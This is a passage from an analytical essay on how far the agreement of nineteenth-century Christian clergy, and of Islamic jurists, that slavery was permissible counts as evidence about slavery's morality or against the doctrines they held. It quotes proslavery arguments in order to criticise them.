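The ministers Stringfellow and Thornwell both thought slavery was permissible, but they disagreed about what it was. Stringfellow defended it as property in human beings, which he held that God had instituted and the Bible sanctioned. Thornwell dismissed talk of such property as "miserable cant" and said that nobody can own a person. At most one of their arguments is sound, so we should not treat them as confirming each other.

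Thornwell admitted that he was badly outnumbered, citing "the unanimity of the civilized world, in its execration of slavery". He appealed to later generations, who he said would judge more impartially once they had seen how the struggle ended. If the South's principles were true, he said, the world must come to them. The world rejected slavery instead, and whatever its reasons, that counts against Thornwell by his own test.

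### How much of the defence clergy wrote

The historian Larry Tise, in *Proslavery* (1987), identified 275 clergymen who published defences of slavery. *The list* (Hale, 2017) reports Tise's finding that these men wrote almost half of all the defences published in America. *The Greatest Proslavery Army* (McDurmon) cites another review, which attributed at least 130 of 279 proslavery publications, or about 47%, to clergy.

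These figures measure how much of the argument ministers supplied, but not how many ministers agreed with it, since most never published anything on the subject. Tise also used a broad definition. Scott Cowin complains in a review on a TCU website that it covers any argument against interfering with slavery. Tise's list includes the Princeton theologian Charles Hodge, though Alan Strange describes him in Crossway's *When the Church Got Slavery Wrong* as an emancipationist who called for slavery to end. It also includes Moncure Conway and William Henry Brisbane, two southerners who later became abolitionists.

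Most surprisingly, Tise found that northerners dominated the oldest generation of these writers, born before 1800, and that Massachusetts produced as many of the 275 as Georgia did. Tise argues that conservative northern ministers, alarmed by the French Revolution, worked out a defence of social order that southerners adopted in the 1830s, when abolitionists began to attack slavery in earnest. Of those who graduated from an American college, 60% did so in the North, though this is weaker evidence than birthplace because southern families often sent their sons north to study.

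### The Quakers, from 1688 to 1776

In 1688 four German Quakers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest against slaveholding by members of their own church. The National Park Service (2025) describes it as the first protest of its kind in Britain's North American colonies. They reminded readers how much people at sea feared being captured by Turks and sold as slaves. They thought Christians who did the same to Africans were behaving worse than the Turks, because they claimed to be Christians (*Transcription of Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688*). They added that many of the Africans had been stolen. Their main principle was the golden rule, which they applied to everyone, "making no difference of what generation, descent or colour they are" (Bill of Rights Institute, *Germantown Friends Antislavery Petition 1688*).

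The protest reached the Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' regional governing body, which voted to take no stand. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not act until 1758, seventy years later, when it barred Quakers who bought or sold slaves from its business meetings. It also sent members, including the preacher John Woolman, to persuade owners to free their slaves. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who still refused to free theirs.

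The argument of 1688 was available to the Quakers for all of those 88 years, and they had accepted the golden rule from the beginning. So the lack of a Quaker consensus against slavery in 1700 was weak evidence that the argument was bad. The unanimity after 1776 is also weak evidence in its favor, because by then the meetings were expelling members who kept slaves. The best evidence comes from the years in between, when slaveholding Quakers listened to men like Woolman and freed their slaves at a financial loss, though nobody had yet threatened to expel them.

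### Man-stealing and the spirit of the text

Some abolitionists also used the Bible to answer the proslavery writers. George Cheever, a Presbyterian pastor, published *The Guilt of Slavery and the Crime of Slaveholding* in 1860, arguing from the Hebrew and Greek. According to Weaver (2022), his central claim was that slavery is perpetual man-stealing, which Paul prohibits in 1 Timothy. McLeod had used the same passage earlier. Exodus 21:16 also imposes death for stealing a man and selling him, a few verses before the law on beating slaves that Stringfellow quoted.

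A defender of slavery could say that the kidnapper committed the crime, and that a planter who inherited his slaves had kidnapped nobody. Cheever used the word "perpetual" to block this reply. If stealing a man is wrong because it takes away his freedom, anyone who keeps him enslaved continues the theft, just as an heir who knows a horse was stolen has no right to keep it. The comparison is good, but it assumes that people own their freedom as they own their horses, which was part of the dispute.

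Other abolitionists conceded individual verses to slavery's defenders and appealed to the spirit of the Bible, above all to the command to love one's neighbour and the belief that God made all people in his image. Thornwell thought this was inconsistent with Protestantism. He asked how the Bible could be an adequate guide to faith and conduct yet morally defective on slavery, and why churches should now turn away slaveholders, whom Paul had received as brothers.

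Antislavery moderates tried to answer him. Molly Oshatz's *Slavery and Sin* (2012) describes Protestants who thought slavery was wrong but could not accept the abolitionists' claim that owning slaves made every slaveholder a sinner. They came to regard slavery as a social sin, which a whole society commits through its laws and customs. A man might inherit slaves in a state that forbids him to free them, treat them as well as the law allows, and want the law changed. On the moderates' view, he takes part in a great wrong without being personally guilty of it in the way a kidnapper is. This view explains how Paul could accept slaveholders as Christians even though slavery was wrong.

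If the apostles did not condemn slavery and later Christians were right to, then Christians must have learned something about morality since the Bible was written. Gutacker (2020), in *Seventeen Centuries of Sin*, quotes Oshatz's judgement that a biblical argument against slavery required a departure from "the entire Protestant understanding of revelation". The idea of social sin was convenient for slaveholders, who could agree that slavery was wrong and wait for society to act.

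### The churches divide

In 1818 the Presbyterian General Assembly, which represented churches in both the North and the South, condemned slavery and called for its end. Strange links the later retreat from this position to the growing profits from cotton. The Methodists wavered too. The Liberator Files' *South Carolina Presbytery & Methodist General Conference* records that in 1836 the national conference in Cincinnati passed a motion, with 122 votes in favour, disapproving of two members who had lectured in support of abolitionism. Not all of the men who voted for the motion approved of slavery. Abolitionism meant immediate emancipation, which many people who disliked slavery thought reckless.

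In 1844 the Methodist conference told James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia, to stop acting as bishop while he owned slaves. The southern delegates objected and the church divided. The Baptists divided in 1845 after northerners on their mission boards refused to appoint slaveholders as missionaries, and the southerners founded the Southern Baptist Convention. Thornwell claimed in his *Report on Slavery* (1852) that the Presbyterians' position was the only one that could save the church from schism. In his 1861 speech *A Southern Christian View of Slavery*, he called for the church to divide.

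Each side was now closer to unanimous, mainly because the churches had separated. We therefore learn little from the near-unanimity of southern Baptists in 1850 that we could not have learned from their opinions in 1844.

Mark Noll, in *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* (2006), describes the conflict as a crisis of biblical interpretation. Most American Protestants believed that the Bible had authority over every question and that ordinary readers could understand it through common sense. When such readers reached opposite conclusions about slavery, they had no higher authority to settle the disagreement. Hull, in *Learning the Lessons of Slavery*, quotes Noll's verdict that the North "lost the exegetical war", the argument about what the text says, and his joke that the most persuasive theologians were Generals Sherman and Grant. Their armies ended slavery without settling how to interpret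 biblical passages about it, such as those in Leviticus.

Gutacker adds that both sides also argued from church history. Defenders of slavery collected past examples of Christian slaveholding, while black writers led the way in using that history to argue against slavery. The two sides therefore shared centuries of Christian tradition as well as a Bible, and they still could not agree.

The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution repudiating slavery in 1995, 150 years after its founding. By then nearly everyone around its members already agreed, so they gave up nothing by supporting it. Southern Baptists would probably have condemned slavery in 1995 whether or not they had any special insight into it, so the resolution adds very little to the evidence that slavery was wrong. It is better evidence of how their reading of the Bible had changed.

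### Enslaved Christians and unbelievers

In South Carolina, where Furman and Thornwell preached, enslaved people outnumbered free people in every census from 1820 to the Civil War. Even if every white person there had sincerely approved of slavery, they would have been a minority of the population. We have no survey of what the others thought, but some wrote about slavery after they escaped or gained their freedom.

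*Slavery and African American Irreligion* (Cameron, 2016) collects several of these accounts. Henry Bibb wrote that slaves, with few exceptions, had "no confidence at all" in white ministers, because those ministers preached that servants must obey their masters. Austin Steward described how his sister was brutally whipped on a Sunday morning, and said that slaves often felt there was no just God for Africans. Daniel Payne, a black minister, told an audience in 1839 that slaves heard their masters pray, knew that slavery was inconsistent with Christianity, and therefore scoffed at religion, and that some even questioned God's existence.

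Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and became the best-known black abolitionist, wrote that his beliefs had ranged from faith in Providence to "the blackest atheism". When his master converted at a Methodist camp meeting in 1832, Douglass hoped that he would free his slaves or at least treat them better. Instead, the master became crueller and now had religious backing for his cruelty. Douglass later declared that he would prefer atheism to the gospel that proslavery ministers preached, but this was not necessarily a rejection of all Christianity. In an appendix to his 1845 *Narrative*, he sharply distinguished the slaveholders' religion from the Christianity of Christ, which he said he loved.

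Charles Ball, who had been a slave in Maryland and further south, reported that slaves on the cotton plantations had little sense of religious duty and that their masters made no effort to teach them any. He is sometimes cited alongside Douglass, but he was describing people whom Christianity had hardly reached, so his account does not show that slaveholders' religion drove anyone away from Christianity.

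Cameron acknowledges that we cannot know how common unbelief was. The men who wrote these narratives were unusual, and most wrote for antislavery readers. But the defenders of slavery have no comparable evidence. White southerners reported that their slaves were contented and devout, yet a slave who told a master otherwise risked a whipping.

Southern Christians as a whole had no consensus on slavery once enslaved people are counted. Christians like Payne accepted much the same scripture as Thornwell but rejected his conclusion. Asking only church members would also have missed the objections of people who refused to become Christians, or stopped being Christians, after hearing that Christianity approved of their enslavement.

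Enslaved people also knew facts on which the proslavery case depended. Stringfellow claimed that slavery is "full of mercy". Thornwell conceded that if slavery were shown to hinder piety and communion with God, it would be "self-condemned", and every good man would have to work for its destruction. Peter Randolph, a former slave whom Cameron quotes, wrote that some masters whipped slaves they caught praying. His testimony, with that of Payne and Douglass, is direct evidence that slavery failed Thornwell's test. Thornwell could have blamed bad masters instead of slavery itself, but that defense is weak because slavery let masters forbid prayer.

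### What produced the proslavery agreement

In *When Slavery Was Called Freedom*, Daly (2002) argues that the North and the South drew different practical conclusions from the same evangelical moral premises. The regions shared the Bible and most of their creeds, so the explanation must lie in something else that differed between them. The obvious candidates are the South's dependence on slave labour and the pressure on anyone there who questioned it.

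The timing fits, since national churches were readier to condemn slavery before cotton made it so profitable, and the South produced most of its religious defences afterwards. Ministers also had interests at stake. In *Proslavery Writing*, Daly says that ministers were more likely to own slaves than members of any other profession, and that southerners drove dissenters on slavery out of the region after 1831. Hull says that southern pastors answered directly to their congregations, which left them little room to challenge what everyone around them believed.

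The ministers need not have been lying. Daly finds that southern evangelicals took worldly success as a sign of God's favour. A planter who thought this way could sincerely conclude from his rising income that God approved of how he earned it. His belief would then depend on the price of cotton rather than on whether slavery was right.

Tise's northern clergymen are the main difficulty for the explanation from economic interest, because few of them had slaves to protect. Massachusetts had more than twice as many white inhabitants as Georgia in 1820, so equal numbers of defenders mean that a white Georgian was considerably more likely to be one. But economic interest still cannot explain the Massachusetts ministers. Fear of disorder explains them better. Thornwell appealed to that fear when he called his side's opponents "atheists, socialists, communists, red republicans, jacobins". Like economic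 interest, such fear could lead people to defend slavery even if slavery was wrong.

Region also helps to explain why northern Christians condemned slavery. Most of them gave up nothing when they condemned slavery in South Carolina, and their churches and newspapers surrounded them with people who agreed. If we discount the agreement among southern Christians because of where they lived, we have to discount some of the agreement among northern Christians for the same reason.

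### What the shared Bible could settle

Before the American Civil War, you could tell little about a white Protestant's view of slavery from his acceptance of the Bible's authority, but a great deal from his living in Charleston. So that doctrine, at least as these communities interpreted it, did not determine their views on slavery. Southern Baptists took both positions while holding a high view of scripture. They defended slaveholding in 1845, and condemned it in 1995 under leaders who insisted that the Bible contains no errors.

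A shared doctrine can still settle some questions. Jehovah's Witnesses agree about blood transfusions partly because a central body interprets the relevant verses for them. The Quakers had a Yearly Meeting that could eventually make a rule and expel people who broke it. Baptists and Presbyterians had the Bible and considerable trust in common sense, but no authority that both the North and the South would obey on slavery.

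The Bible did rule out some defences of slavery. The biologist Josiah Nott argued that black people were a separate and inferior creation, which could have helped slaveholders justify slavery. Proslavery ministers rejected this theory because Genesis traces all human beings to one origin. Thornwell told his audience that defending slavery this way would have brought God's curse. But rejecting Nott's theory did not oblige anyone to free a slave, and the doctrine seems to have restrained its followers most when obeying it required little sacrifice.

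### Whether the defenders had the better textual argument

Many scholars of this dispute conclude that the proslavery writers understood the Bible better than their opponents did but understood morality less well. The historian Eugene Genovese thought that the proslavery side clearly won the biblical debate, apart from one bad argument about Noah's curse, and Hull accepts his verdict. If they are right, Furman's Baptists reported their doctrine accurately, and their mistake was to trust it on slavery. The abolitionists must then have got their moral view from outside the Bible and read it into the text.

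There is evidence for this reading. Thornwell could quote opponents who admitted that the letter of scripture was on his side. John Henry Hopkins, the Episcopal bishop of Vermont, had no plantation to defend. *Signs of Grace* (Micale, 2023) describes how he stressed the weakness of his own intellect to put biblical authority above feelings of injustice. Because he set those feelings aside in deference to the text, his view is better evidence of what the Bible says than the view of a slaveholder who wanted the same answer. But it is poor evidence that slavery was right, since he did not judge that question for himself.

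Daly refuses to say who won, remarking that he has no interest in "handing out grades to dead Christians". The question is easier if we separate two claims. Leviticus 25 makes it hard to deny that the Bible permits some forms of slavery. The claim that it permits slavery as the South practised it is much weaker. Southern law enslaved people because of their African descent, and neither Leviticus nor Paul makes that a ground for slavery. Defenders who wanted a biblical basis for enslaving people by descent turned to Noah's curse on Canaan, the son of Ham, whom they took to be the ancestor of Africans. Even Genovese thought they lost this argument, and the curse in Genesis does not mention Africans or skin colour. Strange quotes Hodge as admitting that Americans would never have enslaved white men in this way.

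The proslavery writers therefore had the stronger argument that the Bible does not condemn all slavery, but they had not shown that it approved of theirs. Hull notes that southern preachers themselves called for laws against breaking up slave families and an end to the ban on teaching slaves to read, because these practices fell short of biblical standards. The proslavery writers' agreement is fairly good evidence that the Bible does not condemn all slavery, but poor evidence that it approved of southern slavery, because their livelihoods depended on that second claim. The next section discusses whether the first claim counts against Christianity.

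Antislavery Christians also drew their morality from the Bible, not only from outside it. The Germantown Quakers took their principle from the gospels and applied it to people whom other Christians had left out. Stringfellow accepted the same principle but denied that it could overrule an explicit biblical permission. They disagreed partly about how to read a book in which general commands and particular laws seem to conflict, and counting verses cannot resolve that disagreement.

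### What the division shows about slavery itself

If we set aside what we now believe about slavery, who agreed with whom in 1850 is modest evidence against it. Most white southern ministers would have defended slavery whether or not it was wrong. Suppose 95% would have defended it if it was permissible and 90% if it was wrong, and the rest would have condemned it. One minister's defence then favours the claim that slavery was permissible by a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, and further defences add even less because the same interests produced them all. A minister would be twice as likely to condemn slavery if it was wrong, so one condemnation would outweigh about a dozen defences even if those defences were independent.

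The most informative judgments are therefore those that conflicted with the speaker's interests or surroundings, and most of these condemned slavery. Slaveholding Quakers freed people whom they could have sold. Brisbane, who had published defences of slavery in South Carolina, changed his mind, freed his slaves and had to leave the state. Hopkins and the other northern defenders of slavery are some evidence on the other side, since they had no slaves to keep, but many of them were judging what the Bible allowed or what would preserve public order. It is hard to find anyone who had been enslaved and defended slavery once free to speak.

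These cases make it more probable that slavery was wrong, though someone who initially thought it clearly permissible might reasonably have wanted more evidence. He could have found it in the Germantown protest, which asked readers whether they would accept being sold and enslaved for life. Stringfellow and Thornwell both wrote at length about the golden rule or the duties of masters, but neither said he would accept being enslaved himself.

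## Whether a community's moral error counts against its doctrine

Furman and Thornwell insisted that the Bible sanctions slavery. Some critics of Christianity agree with them about the Bible, and conclude that it is a bad moral guide. The same argument applies to any belief community whose members once agreed on something monstrous:

1. The doctrine, as its adherents agreed, permitted a grave wrong.
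2. A true or morally reliable doctrine would not permit a grave wrong.
3. So the doctrine is false or unreliable.

The phrase "as its adherents agreed" leaves out a step. Permitting a wrong counts against a doctrine, but its adherents' agreement is only evidence that the doctrine permits it. Suppose a sound doctrine has a 5% chance of permitting some grave wrong and an unsound one has a 30% chance. Someone who starts at even odds and learns for certain that the doctrine permits the wrong should be only about 14% confident that it is sound. But if she learns only that a community defended the wrong, and that its members profited so much that they had an 80% chance of defending it even if their doctrine forbade it, her confidence should fall only to about 49%. A critic therefore has to examine the doctrine itself as well as how slaveholders interpreted it.

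How much a moral error counts against a doctrine also depends on what its adherents claim about it. A single error refutes the claim that the doctrine contains no moral error, but only makes the claim that it is usually right less probable.

### Barnes's case against Christian orthodoxy

In *The Sins of Christian Orthodoxy*, the philosopher Gordon Barnes (2007) defines orthodoxy as whatever the recognized Christian authorities have held to be true and central for most of the religion's history. That includes accepting the New Testament as an authority on faith and conduct. He argues that if the New Testament contains a false moral claim, for example about slavery, then orthodoxy is false, even though no creed mentions slavery.

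Barnes finds two such claims. One comes from the instructions to slaves in Ephesians, which tells them to serve their masters wholeheartedly, and 1 Timothy, which tells them to consider their masters worthy of full respect. Barnes thinks this amounts to recommending servility, a vice he explains with an example from Thomas Hill. A black man always steps aside for white men and never complains when less qualified whites take his job. He does this because he sincerely believes he is owed less than they are, not to stay out of trouble. He therefore denies that all human beings are equal. Roman law gave masters almost unlimited power over slaves, so Barnes concludes that a slave who sincerely accepted the relationship would be making the same mistake.

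The other false claim is that slavery is permissible. No New Testament author states this outright, but Barnes argues that several imply it. Suppose I tell you that my car is almost out of petrol, and you reply, "Just one mile down the road." I can infer that there is a petrol station there and that it is open, because a helpful speaker would have told me if it were closed. The philosopher Paul Grice called this conversational implicature. The New Testament letters contain long lists of things Christians must not do, from lying to bad language, and they discuss slavery directly. We would expect an author who thought slavery was seriously wrong to say so there. This argument is stronger than the one from Jesus's silence, because these authors did write about slavery.

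Such inferences fail when the speaker has a reason to hold back, and fear of Rome may have been one. Some of the letters also give reasons for obedience that have nothing to do with whether slavery is just. 1 Timothy tells slaves to respect their masters so that nobody slanders Christian teaching, and Titus says their good conduct will make that teaching attractive. These reasons also weaken the charge of servility, since a person can submit for the sake of a cause without thinking himself inferior. But 1 Peter supports Barnes. It says that a slave who is beaten for doing right suffers unjustly, so its writer was willing to criticize a master, yet he objected to the beating and not to the ownership. Barnes has made it fairly probable that these writers did not think owning slaves was a serious wrong, but he has not shown that they taught it was permissible, which his conclusion requires.

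### "The adherents misread the text"

The evangelical theologian Wayne Grudem, in Patheos' *Interview* (2006), calls it preposterous to think that the Bible supports slavery of the American kind. He points to a long history of biblical arguments against slavery, and says the alternative would be to admit that the New Testament supported something evil, which he is "simply not willing to do". Someone already certain that the Bible is morally perfect can reason this way, but then no passage could ever count against the Bible, because readers must have misunderstood any passage that seems to permit a wrong.

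The evangelical ministry Desiring God bases its reply on Paul's letters. Paul tells slaves in 1 Corinthians 7 to take their freedom if they can get it, and asks Philemon to receive his former slave Onesimus as "a beloved brother". On this reading, Paul favoured submission to masters without favouring slavery. Barnes reads the letter to Philemon differently. Paul sends Onesimus back, praises Philemon warmly, and offers to pay for any wrong Onesimus has done, but never suggests that Philemon wronged Onesimus by owning him.

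If this was a misreading, church authorities made it as well as slaveholders. Around 340 the Council of Gangra condemned anyone who used religion to teach a slave to despise his master and leave his service. In the fifth century Bishop Theodoret, commenting on 1 Corinthians, told slaves to remain slaves even if they could win their freedom, the opposite of what Desiring God finds in the same letter. In 1548 Pope Paul III declared that anyone, including clergy, could buy and sell slaves publicly. Barnes cites all three. Perhaps they all misread the Bible and the doctrine is true, but for well over a thousand years its most devoted students could not learn from it that slavery was wrong.

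### "The text made concessions to its time"

A believer can accept that the Bible permitted slavery and explain the permission as a concession to people who were not ready for better, as Jesus explained the law on divorce. Barnes quotes a related view from the philosophers Sandra Menssen and Thomas Sullivan, that the human authors garbled part of God's message. Similarly, a child who repeats what an adult told him may get some of it wrong, but we can often tell which parts came from the adult. The nineteenth-century critic Ludwig Feuerbach objected that if readers have to sort the divine parts of a book from the human parts, they are treating it like any other book.

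Barnes does not decide between them, but he denies that approving of slavery could be a minor error. Luther used the Bible's acceptance of slavery to reject the German peasants' demand for an end to serfdom, and slaveholders in the American South used it to defend enslaving millions of people.

We can partly test the idea of a concession. If God made allowances whenever obedience would have been hard, other hard rules should have been relaxed too. But the law of Moses punished the worship of other gods with death, and early Christians died rather than sacrifice to the emperor. A defender needs to explain why giving up slaves would have been harder than that. One possible answer is that idolatry was a choice for each believer, while slavery was part of the whole economy and the Roman state enforced it. That might explain why the apostles did not call for abolition, but not why they did not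 ask Christian masters to free their own slaves, which was legal.

Paul did not mark which of his instructions were concessions. If the explanation is right, a believer who finds that the text permits something can therefore no longer conclude that it is morally permissible.

### "The text points in a direction"

William Webb, a professor of New Testament in Ontario, tries to show how readers can identify concessions. He calls his method of interpretation a "redemptive-movement hermeneutic". According to Christianity Today's summary, the reader compares a passage with the culture of its first audience, sees which way the passage moved them, and continues in that direction, past our own culture if necessary, to an "ultimate ethic". Webb acknowledges that the Bible's treatment of slaves falls short of that ethic, but Deuteronomy 23 moves toward it. It forbids returning a runaway slave to his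 master, whereas the Babylonian laws of Hammurabi imposed death for sheltering one. A reader who continues in that direction will arrive at abolition.

Grudem's *Should We Move Beyond the New Testament to a Better Ethic?* (2004) rejects Webb's method. According to Patheos' *Redemptive Trend*, Grudem complains that Webb uses the Bible's authority to prove that we should move beyond the Bible's moral standards. Chediak's *Women in Ministry and the Home* (2007) adds that the ultimate ethic keeps changing, so the New Testament loses its moral authority. But Grudem also says that the New Testament contains principles that would ultimately lead to the abolition of slavery, and a reply on Patheos observes that this is what Webb means by redemptive movement. That seems right, since both men think the text implies more than its authors demanded, though they disagree about how much more.

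A worse problem with Webb's method is that readers can extend scripture's line of moral change in more than one way. Deuteronomy forbids returning runaway slaves, but Paul returned Onesimus to his master, so on this point the New Testament seems, if anything, to move backwards. And a law that softens slavery may be meant to preserve it.

Islamic law on slavery shows how hard it is to tell whether a community's moral error counts against its doctrine. *The Emancipatory Ethic?* (Bashir, 2026) describes how classical Muslim jurists favoured freedom in hard cases, even against their own principles. If a master freed his slave in the name of Satan, they condemned the words but upheld the emancipation. If a master told a slave, "You are free if I sell you", and then sold him, Ibn Qudama ruled that the slave went free, although a seller normally has no power over what he has sold. When an enslaved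 Muslim and a free unbeliever both claimed to be a child's father, Sarakhsi preferred the unbeliever, because the child would then be free. Yet these jurists regarded slavery as lawful, and Bashir does not think their rulings anticipated its abolition.

Reformers later claimed that these rulings led to abolition. Islamic Law Blog's *Abolitionist Trajectories?* (2026) explains that the Egyptian scholar Muhammad Abduh turned this legal tendency into a divine plan, and that his student Rashid Rida argued that the Quran had legislated to end slavery by stages. But Bashir's *Preserving the Past* (2026) reports that Husayn al-Jisr and Yusuf al-Nabahani accepted the same rulings and denied that they led to abolition, which they considered a modern corruption. It isn't obvious from the rulings who was right, because they made freeing slaves a way to atone for sins, and continuing that practice required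 new slaves.

Webb's direction would be good evidence for Christianity if readers had been able to work out where it led before they knew the answer. We would then expect Christians to have rejected slavery early, and mostly without help from outside. Some Quakers did reject it early, but most Christians took more than 1,700 years to do so.

### "The critics of slavery drew on the same doctrine"

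Someone who blames Christianity for Furman's conclusion has to explain why it did not lead the Germantown Quakers to the same one.

This reply also limits what Christians can claim. If the defence of slavery does not count against Christianity because the Bible left the question open, then the campaign against slavery does not count in its favour. A doctrine deserves credit or blame for its adherents' moral judgements only to the extent that it helped produce them.

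### What the replies cost

If adherents misread a doctrine for centuries, if the practices it permits may be concessions, or if it supports both sides of a dispute, then the wrong they defended does not show that the doctrine is false. But it does make the doctrine a less helpful guide to what to do than a person might have expected. Webb tries to preserve its usefulness, though his method works best for readers who already know which moral conclusion the doctrine is moving toward.

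The loss may be limited to certain questions. Christians have rarely been confused about whether the Bible condemns theft, and their error about slavery is no reason to doubt them on that. But on a new moral question, or an old one they have never seriously disputed, adherents cannot tell whether they are reading their doctrine as accurately as they do on theft or as badly as they once did on slavery, and Furman was not aware of any difference between the two.

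### Brown's slavery conundrum

The historian Jonathan Brown, an American Muslim who teaches at Georgetown University, discusses this problem in *Slavery & Islam* (2019). He wrote it after the Islamic State, or ISIS, had revived slavery in Iraq and Syria, and after a lecture of his on slavery in Islam had caused a public row. As Kılıçaslan (2020), in a review of *Slavery & Islam*, reports, the slavery conundrum consists of three axioms: slavery is slavery, slavery is an intrinsic and gross moral evil, and our pasts have moral authority over us. The conflict is easier to see if we spell it out:

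- slavery is a grave evil at all times;
- the authorities we revere condoned it;
- those authorities are sound moral guides.

These claims cannot all be true if a sound moral guide would not condone a grave evil. "Slavery is slavery" connects the first two by equating what the authorities condoned with what we condemn. The conundrum affects anyone who reveres the past, including Americans who admire slaveholding Founding Fathers, but it is especially hard for Muslims. In a lecture for the Yaqeen Institute, Brown points out that a believer holds that the Quran is God's word and that the Prophet is incapable of moral error, yet feels deep down that slavery is wrong.

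Brown accepts the authority of the past and rejects the other two axioms. He argues that no single definition covers everyone who has been called a slave. People in the Islamic legal category of *riqq* could marry, practise their religion, own some property and go to court. Jurists treated their legal position as similar to that of children and wives. Some of the men commanded armies or ruled Egypt. Some American prisoners, who are not legally slaves, work in shackles for no pay. Brown concludes that we should not judge every legal form of bondage by the horrors of the American plantation. He believes that slavery is evil, but that the evil lies in its consequences, which vary by time and place.

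In *Sanctioned by Sharia?*, a review of Brown's *Slavery & Islam*, Crowcroft accuses Brown of the continuum fallacy, which is denying a distinction because it has no sharp boundary. An example is arguing that nobody is bald because there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. Crowcroft points out that Western practice and the sharia both define a slave as a person whom somebody else legally owns. He is scathing about Brown's attempt to blur this definition, which relies partly on a film character telling someone, "I own you." Azzuhri, in another review of the book, objects that Brown argues as a moral relativist, a position that would make the case for abolition depend on time and place too.

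Brown is right that conditions varied enormously. But Barnes argues that Roman slavery was unjust because of the slave's legal status, however the master behaved. Much the same applies to *riqq*, since an owner could sell a person, and a man could have sex with a woman because he owned her. Brown replies that judges protected women through the concept of harm, and sometimes ruled for those who complained of injury. That protection was real, but it fell well short of a right to refuse. So distinguishing *riqq* from plantation slavery shows that the revered authorities condoned something less terrible than the word "slavery" suggests, but not that it was innocent.

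Brown also holds that for a Muslim the scriptural tradition must outweigh modern moral convictions. Like Grudem's refusal, this means that no moral judgement can count against the doctrine. Brown still opposes what ISIS did. According to Kılıçaslan, one of his reasons is that Muslims have agreed for a century not to practise slavery, and that this consensus is enough to rule out reviving it.

### Ijma and the letter to al-Baghdadi

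That reason carries special weight in Islam because Islamic law gives authority to consensus. *Ijma* is the agreement of all the qualified scholars of a generation on a ruling. Sunni jurists traditionally count it as a source of law alongside the Quran and the example of Muhammad, and support it with a saying attributed to him that his community will never agree on an error. Seton Hall Law School's *Professor Freamon creates website directed at abolishing slavery in the Muslim World* explains that Shia jurists also accept its authority, although they differ on how scholars arrive at it. These jurists therefore treat an *ijma* as settling a question, not just as evidence about it.

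In September 2014 more than a hundred Muslim scholars and leaders, by VICE News' count, published an open letter to the ISIS leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Its summary, in the Wilson Center's *Muslims Against ISIS Part 3*, states that Islam forbids reintroducing slavery, which "was abolished by universal consensus". The scholars added that Muslims had agreed on this for over a century, and that every Muslim country had signed anti-slavery treaties, which the Quran obliges Muslims to keep.

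ISIS could cite an older consensus that slavery is lawful. Islamic Law Blog's *Slavery and Freedom* (2019) notes that slavery appears throughout the *Muwatta* of Malik ibn Anas, an eighth-century work among the earliest on Islamic law. Jurists regulated slavery as a lawful institution for more than a thousand years. Most classical theorists also held that later scholars cannot overturn a settled *ijma* (consensus). If that rule applies here, the older consensus prevails and the letter's argument fails.

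The scholars can avoid this by distinguishing what the law permits from what it requires. The older jurists agreed that owning slaves was permissible, but none thought it was a duty. A ruler may forbid something permissible for the public good, and a state may promise in a treaty to give it up. Kılıçaslan writes that most Muslims who argued for abolition used legal reasoning of this kind, and that only a tiny minority regarded slavery as evil in itself. This makes the two agreements consistent, but the modern one then confirms only that Muslims now have good legal reasons not to practise slavery, not that slavery is wrong. Those reasons might lapse if the treaties did.

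The consensus was also probably not universal. Al-Nabahani, who opposed abolition, lived until 1932. In 1995 an Egyptian appeals court declared the scholar Nasr Abu Zayd an apostate, partly because he denied that a man could lawfully have sex with slaves he had bought. Islamic Law Blog's *The Problem of Slavery in Islamic Law* (2020) notes that Egypt's Court of Cassation confirmed the ruling, and that ISIS also treated that denial as apostasy. The judges were defending a scriptural permission and did not propose to reopen the slave markets, but they plainly did not think slavery was wrong in itself.

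The legal scholar Bernard Freamon has set up a website where Muslim scholars can work towards an *ijma* that slavery must be abolished, which suggests they have not yet reached one. According to Seton Hall Law School's *Bernard Freamon*, he thinks there is now a basis for such a consensus. Freamon, who is a Muslim, writes in *Possessed by the Right Hand* that scholars tolerated and sometimes approved of slave raiding for over 1,300 years, and that this raises disturbing questions about whether Islamic law works.

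The scholars who signed the letter may have claimed more agreement than there was because they hoped to strengthen it. That would have been a respectable aim in 2014, when ISIS was selling Yazidi women, but the possibility means we should treat the letter mainly as evidence of what its signatories thought.

### Vincent's test and Newman's barometer

The best-known Christian test of consensus comes from Vincent of Lérins, a fifth-century monk in Gaul. In the *Commonitory*, he observes that scripture has almost as many interpretations as interpreters, so Christians need a rule for choosing between them. His rule is to hold what has been believed "everywhere, always, by all".

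Vincent prefers the whole church to a small group that breaks away from it. But if a new error infects nearly the whole church, he prefers the church's older belief to what most Christians currently think. He was thinking of the Arians, who denied that Christ was fully God and at one point had won over almost all the Latin bishops. If some of the ancients were mistaken, he relies on a general council. Where no council has ruled, he looks for what approved teachers of different times and places all taught "openly, frequently, persistently". Like Grotius, he looks for agreement among writers who could not all have been under the same local influence.

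This procedure gives the wrong answer when applied to slavery. The Council of Gangra, Theodoret and Pope Gregory I came from different places and centuries, and all told slaves to accept their position. Gregory, for example, wrote around 600 that slaves should not despise their masters. One early bishop, Gregory of Nyssa, attacked the owning of human beings in a sermon on Ecclesiastes, but Vincent's rule would have us set him aside as a lone voice. A Christian who applied the rule in 1750 would have concluded that abolitionism was new and therefore suspect.

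A defender could answer that Vincent was concerned with matters of faith, such as the nature of Christ, and that the church tolerated slavery without making its lawfulness an article of faith. Vincent also allowed doctrine to develop, as long as it grew without turning into something else. This reading is fair, but it makes his test of little use for most moral questions, since the church has not formally defined them.

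John Henry Newman, the English theologian who later became a cardinal, argued in *On Consulting the Faithful in Matters of Doctrine* (1859) that the church should consult ordinary Christians before it defines a doctrine. He meant that the bishops should find out what the laity believe, as we consult a barometer about the weather, and not that they should ask for advice. He thought the laity's beliefs were a sign of what the apostles had handed down, and held that the agreement of the faithful throughout Christendom is the voice of the infallible church. During the Arian controversy, he argued, ordinary believers had kept the true doctrine when many bishops lost it.

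Lay belief is useful evidence only if it responds to what it is supposed to indicate and not to what other people believe. Lay Christians mostly learned their beliefs from their clergy, so their agreement with the clergy adds little. Their disagreement in the Arian period was more informative, because nobody had taught them to disagree. On slavery, most free Christians accepted what the church accepted. If we read their belief as Newman suggests, it correctly indicated what the church had handed down, but it did not show whether slavery was right. Bishops did not consult enslaved Christians, who might well have disagreed.

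### Noonan on change in Catholic teaching

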